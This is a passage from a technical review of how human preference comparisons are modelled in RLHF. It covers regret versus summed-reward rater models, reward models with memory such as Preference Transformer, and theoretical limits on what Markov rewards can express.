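The mistake can even help the system learn. When the van is five moves from its destination, a move in the right direction has an advantage of 0 and a move in the wrong direction has an advantage of −2, so the system gets immediate feedback on each move. Knox and colleagues trained systems by Q-learning on 100 maps, and the systems learned faster from the fitted advantage than from the true reward. This may partly explain why human labels worked so well for Enduro in 2017, since an advantage function would also reward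 progress towards overtaking.

Real fits contain errors, and the unknown constant again causes problems. Suppose the best action in every state is scored +0.1 instead of 0. Driving around a block in four moves then adds 0.4 per circuit, and a system that does not discount future rewards will circle forever. If the best action is scored −0.1, each circuit loses 0.4, and the system will end the episode if it can, even when it ought to continue.

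Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 simulated runs on 90 tiny maps, varying the number of choices, the length of the segments and whether the rater made errors. In each run they used the fitted function in two ways: treating it as a reward and planning ahead, and taking the action with the highest fitted advantage in each state. The results differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict the better method from whether the map's highest-scoring loop had a positive or negative total under the fitted function, and whether the true best policy ended the episode. In the other two runs, both methods were close to optimal.

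As with the van data, adding comparisons that include time after an episode ends brings the fitted values closer to 0 and reduces the harm. Christiano and colleagues avoided most of the problem in 2017 by removing episode endings that depended on behaviour. The summed-reward model may therefore have worked well in those experiments even if their raters judged by regret.

All the choices in the 2023 experiments came from simulated raters who followed the regret model, so the results show what would happen if people did the same. Errors in the fit can still give a system an arbitrary bias for or against ending the episode, so Knox and colleagues do not conclude that the summed-reward model is safe. They prefer taking the action with the highest fitted advantage, which needs no planning. Hejna and colleagues followed a similar idea in 2023 with contrastive preference learning, which uses the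 regret model to learn a policy directly from choices.

### Changing the rater instead of the model

Researchers can also keep the preference model fixed and try to change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with a similar delivery task. In one experiment they displayed each route's summed reward or regret beside it. In another they taught people to calculate one of these quantities and choose by it, and in a third they changed only the question. The summed-reward group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", the regret group saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?", and the control group saw "Which path do you prefer?"

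The table shows how often each model, with no allowance for error, matched people's choices. In each cell, the first figure is for the control group and the second is for the group the researchers tried to influence towards that model. Raters could also call two routes equal, so guessing would not score 50%.

| Intervention | Match with summed reward | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
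| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing people the quantity worked well, but it requires knowing the true reward, which RLHF is meant to learn. Training people is more practical, and the effect of training in summed reward carried over to a new spaceship game with different payoffs, though the effect of training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the regret training tired people out, since that group reported more difficulty concentrating and less confidence in their calculations. Changing the question had a clear effect only for summed reward.

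Nobody had steered the control groups towards either model, and in every row their choices matched regret more often than summed reward. People trained in a model also rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for summed reward. These results support the 2022 finding, but they come from largely the same team and from similar grid games. The groups were also small, with 9 or 10 people each in every experiment except the first.

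Exclusions may also have affected the comparison. In the main training experiment, the researchers replaced 9 of the 19 people they recruited for the summed-reward group because of poor understanding or inattention, but only 1 of the 11 in the regret group.

Better agreement with a model did not always produce a better reward. People trained to use summed reward followed it closely, but the rewards fitted to their choices often led to poor driving. The unknown constant was again a likely cause, because the researchers had picked routes at random and few pairs showed one route reaching the destination early. After they added 50 artificial pairs that did, the fitted rewards led to near-optimal driving more often.

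In another experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so a good decision could have a bad result. One group saw the question about decision-making, and their choices matched regret slightly less often than the control group's (61.2% against 65.9%). The difference could be due to chance, but the experiment provides no evidence that a single question can make people judge decisions instead of outcomes.

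### What raters believe about the driver

The regret model assumes that people compare each action with the best one available and expect optimal behaviour afterwards. But a rater who has watched a clumsy robot may expect it to stay clumsy. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, therefore replace the optimal advantage with the advantage under the policy that the rater believes the system will follow. Two people with the same reward function may then choose differently because they have different expectations of the driver.

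In the main example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but a system that learns to prefer it and then drives imperfectly may go over the edge. In a similar case, suppose a risky road leads to a junction where one turn earns 10 and the other loses 10, while a safe road earns 0. A rater who expects perfect driving values the risky road at 10 and recommends it. If the trained system takes the wrong turn 60% of the time, the risky road is worth −2. The safe road is better whenever the system takes the wrong turn more than half the time.

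In a human study, Dandekar and colleagues primed people to think differently about what the agent could do, and found a statistically significant change in their preferences. In simulations, assuming a perfect agent often did not give the best results. The best results usually came when raters' beliefs were close to an ideal, which the researchers define as the belief that leads raters to give the answers the system learns best from. That ideal is to expect perfect behaviour if the system can learn any policy and has unlimited, error-free choices to learn from, but it may be better to expect mistakes if data is limited or the system is weaker.

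The ideal is hard to apply because it depends on how well the system will perform after training, which raters cannot know when they give their answers. Dandekar and colleagues use it only as a theoretical reference point and don't propose estimating it. Raters' beliefs also make the fitted reward harder to interpret. If raters avoid the cliff road because they distrust the driver, a reward fitted on the assumption that they expect perfect driving may misrepresent that distrust as a dislike of cliffs. A more capable system trained on that reward would then keep taking the long way round.

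## Reward models with a memory

Neither the summed-reward model nor the regret model can describe a rater whose verdict depends on earlier events that the state leaves out. Researchers have built reward models with a memory that can, and systems trained on them have often scored higher than systems trained on a memoryless reward. It is much less certain that the memory caused the higher scores.

### A key and a treasure

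Early and colleagues use a simple navigation task as an example. An agent moves around a square for 100 steps and observes only its own position. Each step inside a treasure zone near the top earns a reward of 1, but only if the agent has already passed through a key zone near the bottom. The same action in the same position can therefore earn 1 or 0. A memoryless reward model depends only on position and action, so it has to assign a single value in between. It can also reward the agent for visiting the key zone, but then it gives too much reward to agents that collect the key and never reach the treasure.

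The reward becomes Markov again if the state also records whether the agent has the key. The same fix works for any reward that depends on the past, because a designer can always put the entire history into the state. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) formalizes this, which makes it possible to compare the same plan after a traumatic history and after an elating one.

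In this general form, the repair explains nothing, because if each history is its own state, any set of consistent verdicts counts as Markov. A rater's verdict on one history also gives no information about any other, and with five possible actions at each step, there are about 8 × 10⁶⁹ different sequences of 100 actions. The repair is useful only when a small memory is enough and someone can write it down or learn it from data. In the key task, for example, a single yes-or-no fact replaces the whole history.

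### Memory that a designer supplies

A designer who understands the task can write the memory as a finite automaton, which is a list of states with rules for moving between them. A reward machine is a finite automaton that also outputs a reward at each move. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes reward machines as having just enough memory to make the reward Markov again, so that standard learning algorithms work.

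Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, use an automaton in place of the human rater. In one of their games, an agent on a 7-by-7 grid needs a key to open a chest that contains a sword, and needs both the sword and a shield to defeat a dragon. The automaton keeps track of how far the agent has got. A program then scores each trajectory:

score = w₁ × (subgoals completed in order) − w₂ × (distance to the next subgoal)

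The weight w₁ is much larger than w₂, so distance mainly affects the ranking of trajectories with the same number of completed subgoals. With weights of 10 and 1, an agent that has completed two subgoals and is five squares from the third scores 15. An agent that has completed one subgoal and is one square from the second scores 9. The program labels the first trajectory as preferred, and a reward model learns from many such comparisons. It receives the automaton's state along with the agent's position, so the reward it learns is Markov in the enlarged state.

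In Alinejad and colleagues' experiments, this worked better than reward machines with hand-set rewards. They also prove that the resulting policy is close to optimal, but only by assuming that the learned return is close to the true return on most trajectories. Rankings alone can't guarantee this, since doubling every reward leaves the rankings unchanged.

This method uses no human judgments, and the designer supplies the automaton that serves as memory. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes constructing such automata as a critical challenge, even for tasks with known rules. Nobody knows in advance which automaton would fit a human rater, or whether a small one would.

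### Memory that a network learns

Early and colleagues learn the memory and the reward together. They assume that a person values a trajectory as follows:

return = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

Here h is a hidden state that serves as the memory, and δ is the rule that updates it after each step. In the key task, h starts at 0, changes to 1 when the agent enters the key zone, and then stays at 1. The standard model is the special case in which h never changes. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) allows the rater a wider class of hidden states, including ones whose next value depends on more than their present value.

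To estimate R and δ, Early and colleagues use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that carries a set of numbers from step to step and learns what to store in them. They limited the memory to two numbers so that they could plot it. They compared three designs:

- The first reads the whole trajectory and predicts the return from the final memory. Subtracting successive predictions gives a reward for each step.
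- The second outputs a reward at every step and adds these up, so the training adjusts the rewards directly.
- The third does the same but also feeds the current state and action straight to the output, which leaves the memory free to store only what the present doesn't show.

The researchers built five tasks, each of which needs a different memory.

| Task | When the agent earns reward | What the memory must hold |
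|---|---|---|
| Timer | The treasure costs 1 per step for the first half of the episode and pays 1 per step afterwards | Time elapsed |
| Moving | The treasure zone slides left and right | The zone's position and direction |
| Key | The treasure pays only after the agent collects the key | Whether the agent has the key |
| Charger | The treasure pays more if the agent has spent longer in a charging zone | The amount of charge |
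| Lunar Lander | A spacecraft must spend 50 steps on a landing pad, then take off and hover | Steps spent on the pad |

On the key task, a memoryless network predicted the return with a mean squared error of 7.76, which is a typical error of about 2.8 points. The three designs with memory had mean squared errors between 0.36 and 0.49, or typical errors of 0.6 to 0.7 points. However, a model can predict returns well and still assign credit to the wrong steps. The first design with memory predicted returns best, but its squared error on individual rewards was 0.010 per step, hardly better than the memoryless network's 0.011. The other two designs had errors of 0.002 and 0.001.

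The agent needs the memory as well. Halfway up the square, the best move is down towards the key at first and up towards the treasure later, and an agent that sees only its position can't tell which applies. Early and colleagues therefore gave the agent the learned memory along with the reward. Agents that received the true reward without memory did badly. Agents trained with the third design came closest to those that received both the true reward and the true memory. On Timer and Lunar Lander they outperformed them, perhaps because the learned memory was easier to use.

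These results came from favourable conditions. A program labelled each trajectory with its exact total reward, which is far more informative than a choice between two clips. The third design tolerated errors in these labels, and on nearly every measure it outperformed a memoryless network trained on perfect labels until the researchers swapped at least 30% of its labels between trajectories. But they had designed the tasks to need memory, so a memoryless network was bound to fail. The experiments show that a network can learn a small memory from labels on whole trajectories, but they provide no evidence about whether people's judgements depend on one.

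### Preference Transformer

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, fitted a reward model with memory to human choices. Their model scores a segment of H steps as

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H

and puts the difference between two scores into the usual logistic formula. Each reward rₜ can depend on everything in the segment up to step t. Each importance weight wₜ can depend on the whole segment, including what happens later. If every weight is 1 and every reward ignores the past, this is the summed-reward model. The weights could also follow a discount curve of any shape, or favour the worst moment and the end, as the peak-end rule does.

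A transformer, the type of network used in large language models, computes both quantities. Its attention layers allow the output for one step to draw on other steps. The first layer blocks access to later steps, so the rewards can use only the past. The final layer, which produces the weights, can use every step. The weights always add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average rather than a sum, and a longer segment doesn't score higher just because of its length. This did no harm in the experiments because every clip had 100 steps and lasted about 3 seconds.

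Kim and colleagues use the weights only to fit the choices, then train the agent with rₜ alone as the reward. Suppose one step has a weight of 0.6 and a reward of 1, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a reward of 2. The first contributes three times as much to the predicted choice (0.6 against 0.2), but the second gives the agent twice the reward. Dropping the weights gets closer to what the viewer values if they reflect where the viewer happened to look, but loses some of that information if they reflect what the viewer cares about. We can't tell from the choices which is right, because the predictions depend only on the product of weight and reward. *PrefMMT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a successor, avoids the problem by having no separate weights. It adds up history-dependent rewards and gives the agent those same rewards.

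Preference Transformer also has a short memory. During the agent's training, its input is only the last 100 steps, so a key collected 101 steps ago no longer affects the reward. An LSTM can in principle retain that information until the end of the episode.

### Results with human choices

Kim and colleagues made the comparisons themselves, between 100 and 1,000 per task, reasoning that experts give cleaner labels than crowd workers. They then trained policies by implicit Q-learning, a method that learns from recorded behaviour without further trial and error. The tasks fell into three groups: AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot finds its way through a maze; locomotion, in which a one-legged or two-legged robot moves forward; and manipulation, in which a robot arm lifts a cube or moves a can. The table gives average scores. For AntMaze and locomotion, 0 is the score of a random policy and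 100 that of an expert one. For manipulation, the score is the percentage of successful attempts.

| Reward used in training | AntMaze | Locomotion | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's true reward | 58.8 | 84.4 | 78.6 |
| Memoryless model | 20.2 | 62.4 | 72.8 |
| LSTM | 24.3 | 71.0 | 68.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 49.4 | 83.7 | 74.7 |

Preference Transformer scored highest of the three learned rewards in every group, by a wide margin in AntMaze and a narrow one in manipulation. The LSTM, which uses the third design from Early and colleagues, also has a memory, but it scored below the memoryless model in manipulation and only slightly above it in AntMaze. Having a memory is evidently not enough to improve the score. Most of the locomotion gap between the memoryless model and Preference Transformer comes from one dataset for Hopper, a one-legged robot, on which the memoryless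 model scored 11.6 and Preference Transformer scored 84.5. On the other three locomotion datasets, they averaged 79 and 83.

In clips from AntMaze, the importance weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the model identifies the events that matter to people. They may well be right, but recognising either event doesn't require memory, because the robot's posture and velocity are already part of the state.

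The double backflip is a better case for memory. With 300 human comparisons, Hopper learned to turn over twice in each jump when it trained on Preference Transformer's reward, but not when it trained on a memoryless one. A reward for exactly two turns must depend on how many turns Hopper has already made, so the goal itself requires memory, whatever the rater's habits of judgement.

Unlike Early and colleagues, Kim and colleagues gave the agent no memory in their main experiments. When they added the previous step's predicted reward to the agent's observations, the AntMaze average fell from 49.4 to 37.8. They suspect the drop was due to implicit Q-learning, whose settings suit a memoryless agent.

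### A better-tuned memoryless model

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, object to combining a history-dependent reward with a learning algorithm that assumes a Markov one, which they call theoretically inconsistent. Their own method has neither a memory nor a separate reward model. It relies on the fact that, for a fixed policy, the values of actions determine the reward:

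r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the next state)

Inverse Preference Learning computes rewards from Q-values. If an action is worth 5, the next state is worth 4 and γ is 0.99, the reward must be 5 − 0.99 × 4 = 1.04. The method adjusts the Q-values until these rewards, added up over each segment, predict the rater's choices. It also penalises large rewards, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the choices unchanged and the Q-values could otherwise grow without limit. It still assumes a Markov reward and an unweighted sum.

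Hejna and Sadigh tested it on the locomotion and manipulation tasks, using the human choices that Kim and colleagues had collected. It beat Preference Transformer's published results on five of eight datasets and used less than a tenth as many parameters.

Their second comparison is more informative about memory. They built a memoryless reward model, tuned it carefully, and trained it on randomly chosen parts of each clip as well as whole clips. It averaged 87.8 in locomotion and 79.7 in manipulation, above Preference Transformer's 83.7 and 74.7. The memoryless model that Kim and colleagues used had scored 62.4 and 72.8 on the same choices. Better training therefore raised the memoryless model's locomotion score by 25 points, more than Preference Transformer's 21-point lead over the earlier memoryless model.

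The better-tuned model still scored 14 points lower than Preference Transformer on the Hopper dataset that had accounted for most of the gap. Hejna and Sadigh also did not test on AntMaze, where Preference Transformer had its largest lead.

### Crowd workers and later benchmarks

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested AntMaze in *Uni-RLHF*, a benchmark labelled by about 100 crowd workers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning. They fitted a memoryless network and a transformer modelled on Preference Transformer to the same choices, then trained policies with three offline algorithms. In each cell of the table, the first score is for the memoryless reward and the second is for the transformer. Adroit is a set of tasks for a simulated robot hand.

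| Learning algorithm | Locomotion | AntMaze | Adroit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning | 73.3, 69.1 | 55.9, 56.1 | 49.3, 54.1 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 50.1, 55.7 | 37.1, 50.1 | 40.2, 42.2 |
| TD3BC | 51.9, 71.8 | 23.8, 25.4 | 1.8, 5.6 |

The transformer is ahead in eight of the nine cells. Yuan and colleagues suggest that it captures key events in a way closer to human judgement. But its lead in AntMaze is 13 points with conservative Q-learning and almost zero with implicit Q-learning, the algorithm that Kim and colleagues used. The human choices are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how each algorithm uses the reward.

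The memoryless model leads in only one cell, and that lead depends on the same Hopper dataset as before, this time with the opposite result. The memoryless model scored 87.1 and the transformer 22.7. Without that dataset, the transformer would lead in locomotion by about 3 points. Both studies used implicit Q-learning on this dataset, but with different raters and numbers of training runs. Because their results differ so much on a single dataset, they are weak evidence about human judgement.

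The newest comparison, *PrefMoE*, favours transformers more clearly. In AntMaze, the memoryless reward averaged 25.6, PrefMMT 48.6 and PrefMoE 55.0. Transformers also led on average in locomotion and manipulation, although the memoryless model was slightly ahead on one task, closing a window. On one of the large mazes, the memoryless model scored only 6.4, which *PrefMoE* attributes to a lack of long-range context that cleaning the labels could not supply. That explanation is hard to accept because Yuan and colleagues reported 49.9 for a memoryless model on the same maze dataset, with labels from the same collection and the same learning algorithm, which is higher than PrefMoE's 44.8.

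Some of PrefMoE's advantage comes from handling disagreement among raters. It combines four sub-networks and varies the weight given to each from segment to segment. Its lead over PrefMMT, which has one network, was negligible with labels from 10 people and substantial with labels from 100. Other kinds of network can help too. *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that rewards from a diffusion model, a type of network best known for generating images, led to better locomotion than rewards from memoryless networks or transformers.

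### Memory or capacity

Preference Transformer differs from the memoryless model in having a memory and importance weights, and in being much larger. The reward model and the agent's networks together have 2.9 million parameters with Preference Transformer and 0.35 million with the memoryless model. A larger network may fit the same choices better or produce a reward that is easier to learn from. When Hejna and Sadigh shrank a memoryless reward model and the agent's networks to about 14,000 parameters in total, the method could no longer fit the data well and produced worse policies. Capacity can therefore matter even when no model in the comparison has a memory.

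Kim and colleagues collected useful evidence on this for another purpose. They repeated their experiments with synthetic labels like those of 2017, which follow the summed-reward model exactly, so the transformer had no human memory to capture. In AntMaze it still beat the memoryless model by about 50 to 26, nearly as large a lead as with human labels. Most of the AntMaze lead therefore seems to have little to do with how people judge. Kim and colleagues think that access to history produces a better-shaped reward, meaning one that guides the agent earlier.

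In locomotion, however, the two models scored almost the same with synthetic labels (79.6 and 80.1), and the 21-point gap appeared only with human labels. We would expect this if people's judgements depended on history, but also if human choices were noisier and the memoryless model was badly tuned for noise. Hejna and Sadigh got higher scores from the same human choices, which favours the second explanation.

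All these scores measure trained agents, and the agent's learning algorithm can hide or exaggerate differences between reward models. A more direct test would compare how well the models predict human choices that the researchers held back from fitting, as Knox and colleagues did for the delivery van. Researchers could fit three versions of one network to the same choices:

- one with access to earlier steps
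- one without that access
- one without that access but with a learned weight for each position in the clip

The third version allows for discounting or extra attention to the end, neither of which requires memory of events. If the first version predicted held-out choices better than both others, that would be good evidence that history affects the raters' judgements. The memoryless versions should have at least as many working parameters as the first and be tuned as carefully. Running the same comparison on synthetic labels would show how much of any advantage comes from the network alone.

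The test could be sharper if it compared clips that contain the same states and actions in a different order. Suppose a van drives two loops from its depot, one past a school and one along a river, and the state is its position. One clip shows the school loop first, and the other shows the river loop first. Every memoryless model with equal weights predicts an even split between them, however many parameters it has. The regret model does too, since both clips start and end at the depot. If raters consistently preferred one order, either the timing of events or their history must have affected the choice.

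## Preferences that no Markov reward can express

Suppose a person watches clips of a robot taking two steps, each of which is either A or B, and the person likes variety. They prefer AB to AA, and they prefer BA to BB. If the state does not record what the robot did before, a Markov reward has to give A the same reward a wherever it comes, and B the same reward b. With any positive discount factor γ, the two preferences require

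AB over AA: a + γb > a + γa, so b > a

BA over BB: b + γa > b + γb, so a > b

Both cannot hold, so no Markov reward fits this person.

The proof assumes only that the second step has positive weight, so it also holds with a hyperbolic discount or extra weight on the ending. The regret model fails too, because all four clips start and end in the same state and regret therefore ranks them by their rewards alone. The conflict disappears if the state records the last choice, because a reward of 1 for each change and 0 for each repetition then fits both preferences.

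More data would not help either. Suppose the person picks the varied clip 80% of the time in both pairs. In the logistic formula, the probability of choosing AB over AA depends on b − a, and that of choosing BA over BB depends on a − b, so the two probabilities must add up to 100%, but here they add up to 160%. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit sets a equal to b and predicts 50% for both. To an engineer, the person would appear to have no preference, and a system trained on the fitted rewards would have no reason to vary its behavior.

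### Three kinds of task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved general results of this kind. They imagine a designer, Alice, who knows what she wants from a learning agent, Bob, but can tell him only through a reward function. What she wants can take three forms:

- a set of acceptable policies
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
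- a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length

Of the forms Alice's preferences can take, a ranking of trajectories is closest to what raters supply. Abel and colleagues prove that, for each form, there are environments in which Alice can have a preference that no Markov reward expresses.

Their main example has two states and two actions. Alice wants Bob to use a different action in each state and doesn't mind which action he uses in which. Let p and q be the rewards for the two actions in the first state, and u and v the rewards for the same actions in the second. If Bob visits each state once, the acceptable trajectories are worth p + γv and q + γu, and the unacceptable ones p + γu and q + γv. Each pair adds up to p + q + γ(u + v), so the acceptable trajectories cannot both be worth more than both unacceptable ones. Changing the discount factor or the transitions between the states doesn't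 help. A more familiar case is a robot on a grid that may travel in any direction as long as it never turns.

Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that find a suitable reward whenever one exists and report when none does. The algorithms first compute how often a policy takes each action in each state, giving later visits less weight. The policy's value is the sum of the rewards multiplied by these counts, so it is linear in the rewards. Each of Alice's demands therefore becomes a linear inequality with the rewards as unknowns, and the algorithms use linear programming to search for rewards that satisfy all of them by the widest margin. If the widest margin is zero, no Markov reward meets her demands. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithms only have to compare them with policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state.

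In principle, the same program could check a rater's recorded choices, but the rater would have to make no mistakes, because one careless answer can make the inequalities impossible to satisfy.

The researchers ran their algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, a reward could express only some of the sets, and the share fell as the policies within a set became less alike. A reward could express more sets when Alice allowed acceptable policies to differ in value, as long as each had a higher value than every unacceptable one. For example, suppose there are two states and two actions, and she rejects only the policy that uses the second action in both states. A lower reward for the second action puts that policy last, but no reward can make the other three equal and still better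 than it.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives the exact condition for meeting this looser standard. Each policy is represented as a point whose coordinates are its discounted visit counts. A single reward can separate acceptable from unacceptable policies if and only if the convex hull of the acceptable points, the smallest convex shape containing them, does not intersect the convex hull of the unacceptable points. In the two-state example, the hulls intersect because the point halfway between the acceptable policies is also halfway between the unacceptable ones.

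Two rewards, each with a required minimum, can solve the problem because together they set a lower and an upper limit on how often Bob uses the second action. If Bob alternates between the two states forever and γ is 0.9, the discounted number of uses is 0 or 10 under the unacceptable policies and about 4.7 or 5.3 under the acceptable ones, so limits of 2 and 8 separate them.

### When a Markov reward is enough

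Another counterexample from Abel and colleagues is much less convincing. Bob's first action keeps him in the left-hand state forever, but Alice also insists on what he would do in the right-hand state, which he never reaches. Two policies that differ only there earn the same reward under any reward function. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) object in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that the two policies produce identical experiences, so a goal defined by outcomes cannot favour either. This seems right for RLHF, where raters see only what a system does. The objection doesn't apply to the example with two actions in two states.

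Bowling and colleagues start from a person's preferences between histories, including gambles over histories, and work out exactly when a Markov reward can represent them. They need five conditions. Four come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s:

- Completeness: the person can rank any two gambles, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
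- Independence: a person who prefers X to Y also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- Continuity: if Y ranks between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

These four guarantee a utility for every history. They also guarantee a reward of sorts, since each step can earn the change in utility that it brings, but that reward may depend on everything that came before. The fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference, removes this dependence. For any first event t and any two continuations F and G, it requires

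u(t, then F) − u(t, then G) = γ(t) × [u(F) − u(G)]

where u is utility and γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. Bowling and colleagues write the condition as indifference between two gambles, so that it refers only to preferences.

An earlier event can therefore weaken or cancel a preference between two continuations, but it cannot reverse it. The person who loves variety breaks this rule by wanting B after A and A after B. Alice also breaks it in the two-state example.

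A Markov reward with a discount γ(t) can represent a person's preferences if and only if all five conditions hold. The discount may differ from one event to another. Most RLHF uses a constant discount, which requires the fifth condition to hold with the same γ for every event.

Deriving preferences over policies from preferences over histories requires a further assumption. Bowling and colleagues assume that a person prefers one policy to another if, from some point onwards, they always prefer the histories the first has produced so far. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe this as one natural choice among several and expect other choices to lead to different results.

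### A discount that varies

Silviu Pitis had already asked what kind of discounting a rational person should use, in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The answer rests on seven axioms. Four are a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. The other three are:

- The person is indifferent between policies that lead to identical behaviour from the present state.
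- Today's preferences about tomorrow's plans agree with tomorrow's.
- What happens in the very distant future makes almost no difference.

From these Pitis derives

value = R(s, a) + γ(s, a) × (expected value of what follows)

Here γ may vary with the state and the action, and it may exceed 1 for some actions as long as the future is discounted in the long run.

A constant discount may not be enough. Suppose two continuations are worth 10 and 0, and the difference between them shrinks to 9 after one initial action but to 5 after another. A constant discount would have to equal both 0.9 and 0.5.

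Pitis gives the example of a walker on a cliff with three endless parallel paths. The designer values the low path at 100, the middle one at 0 and the high one at 50. The walker can jump down a level but cannot climb back, and the designer also values four routes that include jumps. Pitis fits a Markov reward with a constant discount to the high path and the four routes, then uses it to value the other two paths. In the worked example, this gives the low path −30 and the middle one −20, which reverses the designer's order. Every constant discount produces this reversal, even though the designer's values satisfy all seven axioms.

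For any such preferences, there is still exactly one MDP with a given constant discount whose optimal value function matches the true value of the best policy. But that MDP can give the wrong values for suboptimal policies. This limits its use for RLHF, because raters mostly compare imperfect behaviour, and the model has to fit those comparisons.

The 2019 result concerns only the discount, since Pitis assumes that preferences do not depend on history. Pitis also doubts that trajectories are the right things to compare. If a robot risks a disaster but avoids it by luck, a rater may judge either the outcome or the decision. The axioms therefore apply to pairs of a starting state and a policy, before chance has determined the outcome. Raters in RLHF see clips in which the outcome is already settled.

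### Several objectives, risk and possibility

It is hard to check whether a real goal satisfies the axioms. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, instead examine which of three common kinds of goal a Markov reward with a constant discount can express.

Whether a Markov reward can express a preference depends on what "express" means. If the designer only wants one particular policy to be the best, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, some Markov reward will make it so. Skalse and Abate use a stricter test. They require the reward to rank all policies as the designer does, including policies that act partly at random, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex task and the ranking of the others therefore matters.

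When a designer has several objectives, a Markov reward can pass this test only if the goal amounts to a weighted sum of them. It can't express the aim of doing as well as possible on whichever objective is going worst. A robot that serves two people with this aim has to know whom it has served so far. Limits can also violate independence, which forbids mixing from reversing a ranking. Bowling and colleagues point out that an option that breaks a limit on average can become acceptable in a gamble with an option well inside the limit.

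A single scalar reward also cannot express preferences that give one objective strict priority over another. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops the continuity axiom, so each reward becomes a list of numbers, and the second number matters only when the first numbers are equal. In one of the paper's cases, a person considers any chance of a disaster, however small, worse than any safe result. Two numbers can represent this person's preferences, one for safety and one for everything else.

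A Markov reward cannot always give avoiding a disaster strict priority over everything else, but this particular failure probably matters little in practice. If any two available policies that differ in risk differ by at least one in 1,000, and their other rewards differ by at most 10, then a penalty of more than 10,000 for the disaster ranks them exactly as strict priority would. A finite penalty fails only when differences in risk can be arbitrarily small, which happens once policies may act at random. Even then, few people would give up something they value to avoid a risk of one in a trillion.

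Aversion to risk is a more serious problem because it is common. Many people would take a certain reward of 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists describe such people with a utility that flattens out as the total reward grows, such as its square root. The certain 5 then has a utility of 2.24, and the gamble averages 1.66. But the utility that a step adds depends on the total so far. A step that earns 4 adds 2 to the square root if the total is 0, and only 0.76 if the total is already 5.

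Skalse and Abate prove that choosing a different Markov reward cannot fix this. If two Markov rewards rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return equals the other multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant, so neither can be a curved function of the other. The theorem can fail if the environment rules out many sequences, for instance if no state can be reached by two different routes, so that each state determines its history.

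The remaining kind of goal, which Skalse and Abate call modal, concerns what could happen. One example is that a robot should always be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it ever does. In a building with a known layout, an ordinary reward can penalise every place with no way back, but no single reward does this for all buildings. If a rater marks the robot down for letting a door lock behind it, the fitted reward may penalise that door, and the robot learns nothing about one-way doors elsewhere. In a related result, Abel and colleagues found that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward expresses it in all of them.

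### Optimal policies without a reward

A preference that no reward can express may still have a best policy. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) proves this without assuming that an MDP generates the person's preferences or the environment's behaviour. Its model, the Direct Preference Process, has observations, actions and a fixed number of steps. The environment's response may depend on the whole history, and the person ranks probability distributions over complete trajectories.

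A best policy exists if these preferences are complete, transitive and consistent. Consistency is a weaker form of independence. It requires that if X is at least as good as Y, mixing each with the same Z at the same odds does not make the mixture with X worse than the mixture with Y.

The proof works backwards from the end. For every history with one step left, it selects an action whose result is at least as good as any other action's. Consistency ensures that these choices remain best when chance mixes their results with others, so the same method works for each earlier step. Reinforcement learning normally does this with numerical values, but this proof needs only comparisons.

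Complete and transitive preferences do not guarantee that an optimal policy exists. Colaço Carr and colleagues construct a case in which a person at the start wants the agent to avoid a certain action later, but wants the agent to take it when the time comes, so no policy is best from both points of view.

In one of their examples, a person judges by expected reward as long as disaster is impossible, and only by the chance of disaster once it is possible. No reward can represent these preferences, even one that depends on the whole history, so adding memory to the state does not help here as it did for the lover of variety. The preferences are still consistent, and a best policy exists.

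Knowing that an optimal policy exists does not show how to find it from a few hundred human comparisons, and the policy may need to remember the entire history. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that an agent with limited memory can be optimal only if, whenever it cannot tell several histories apart, some action is best for all of them. For example, an agent that forgets its last choice cannot reliably alternate between A and B, however well the goal is described.

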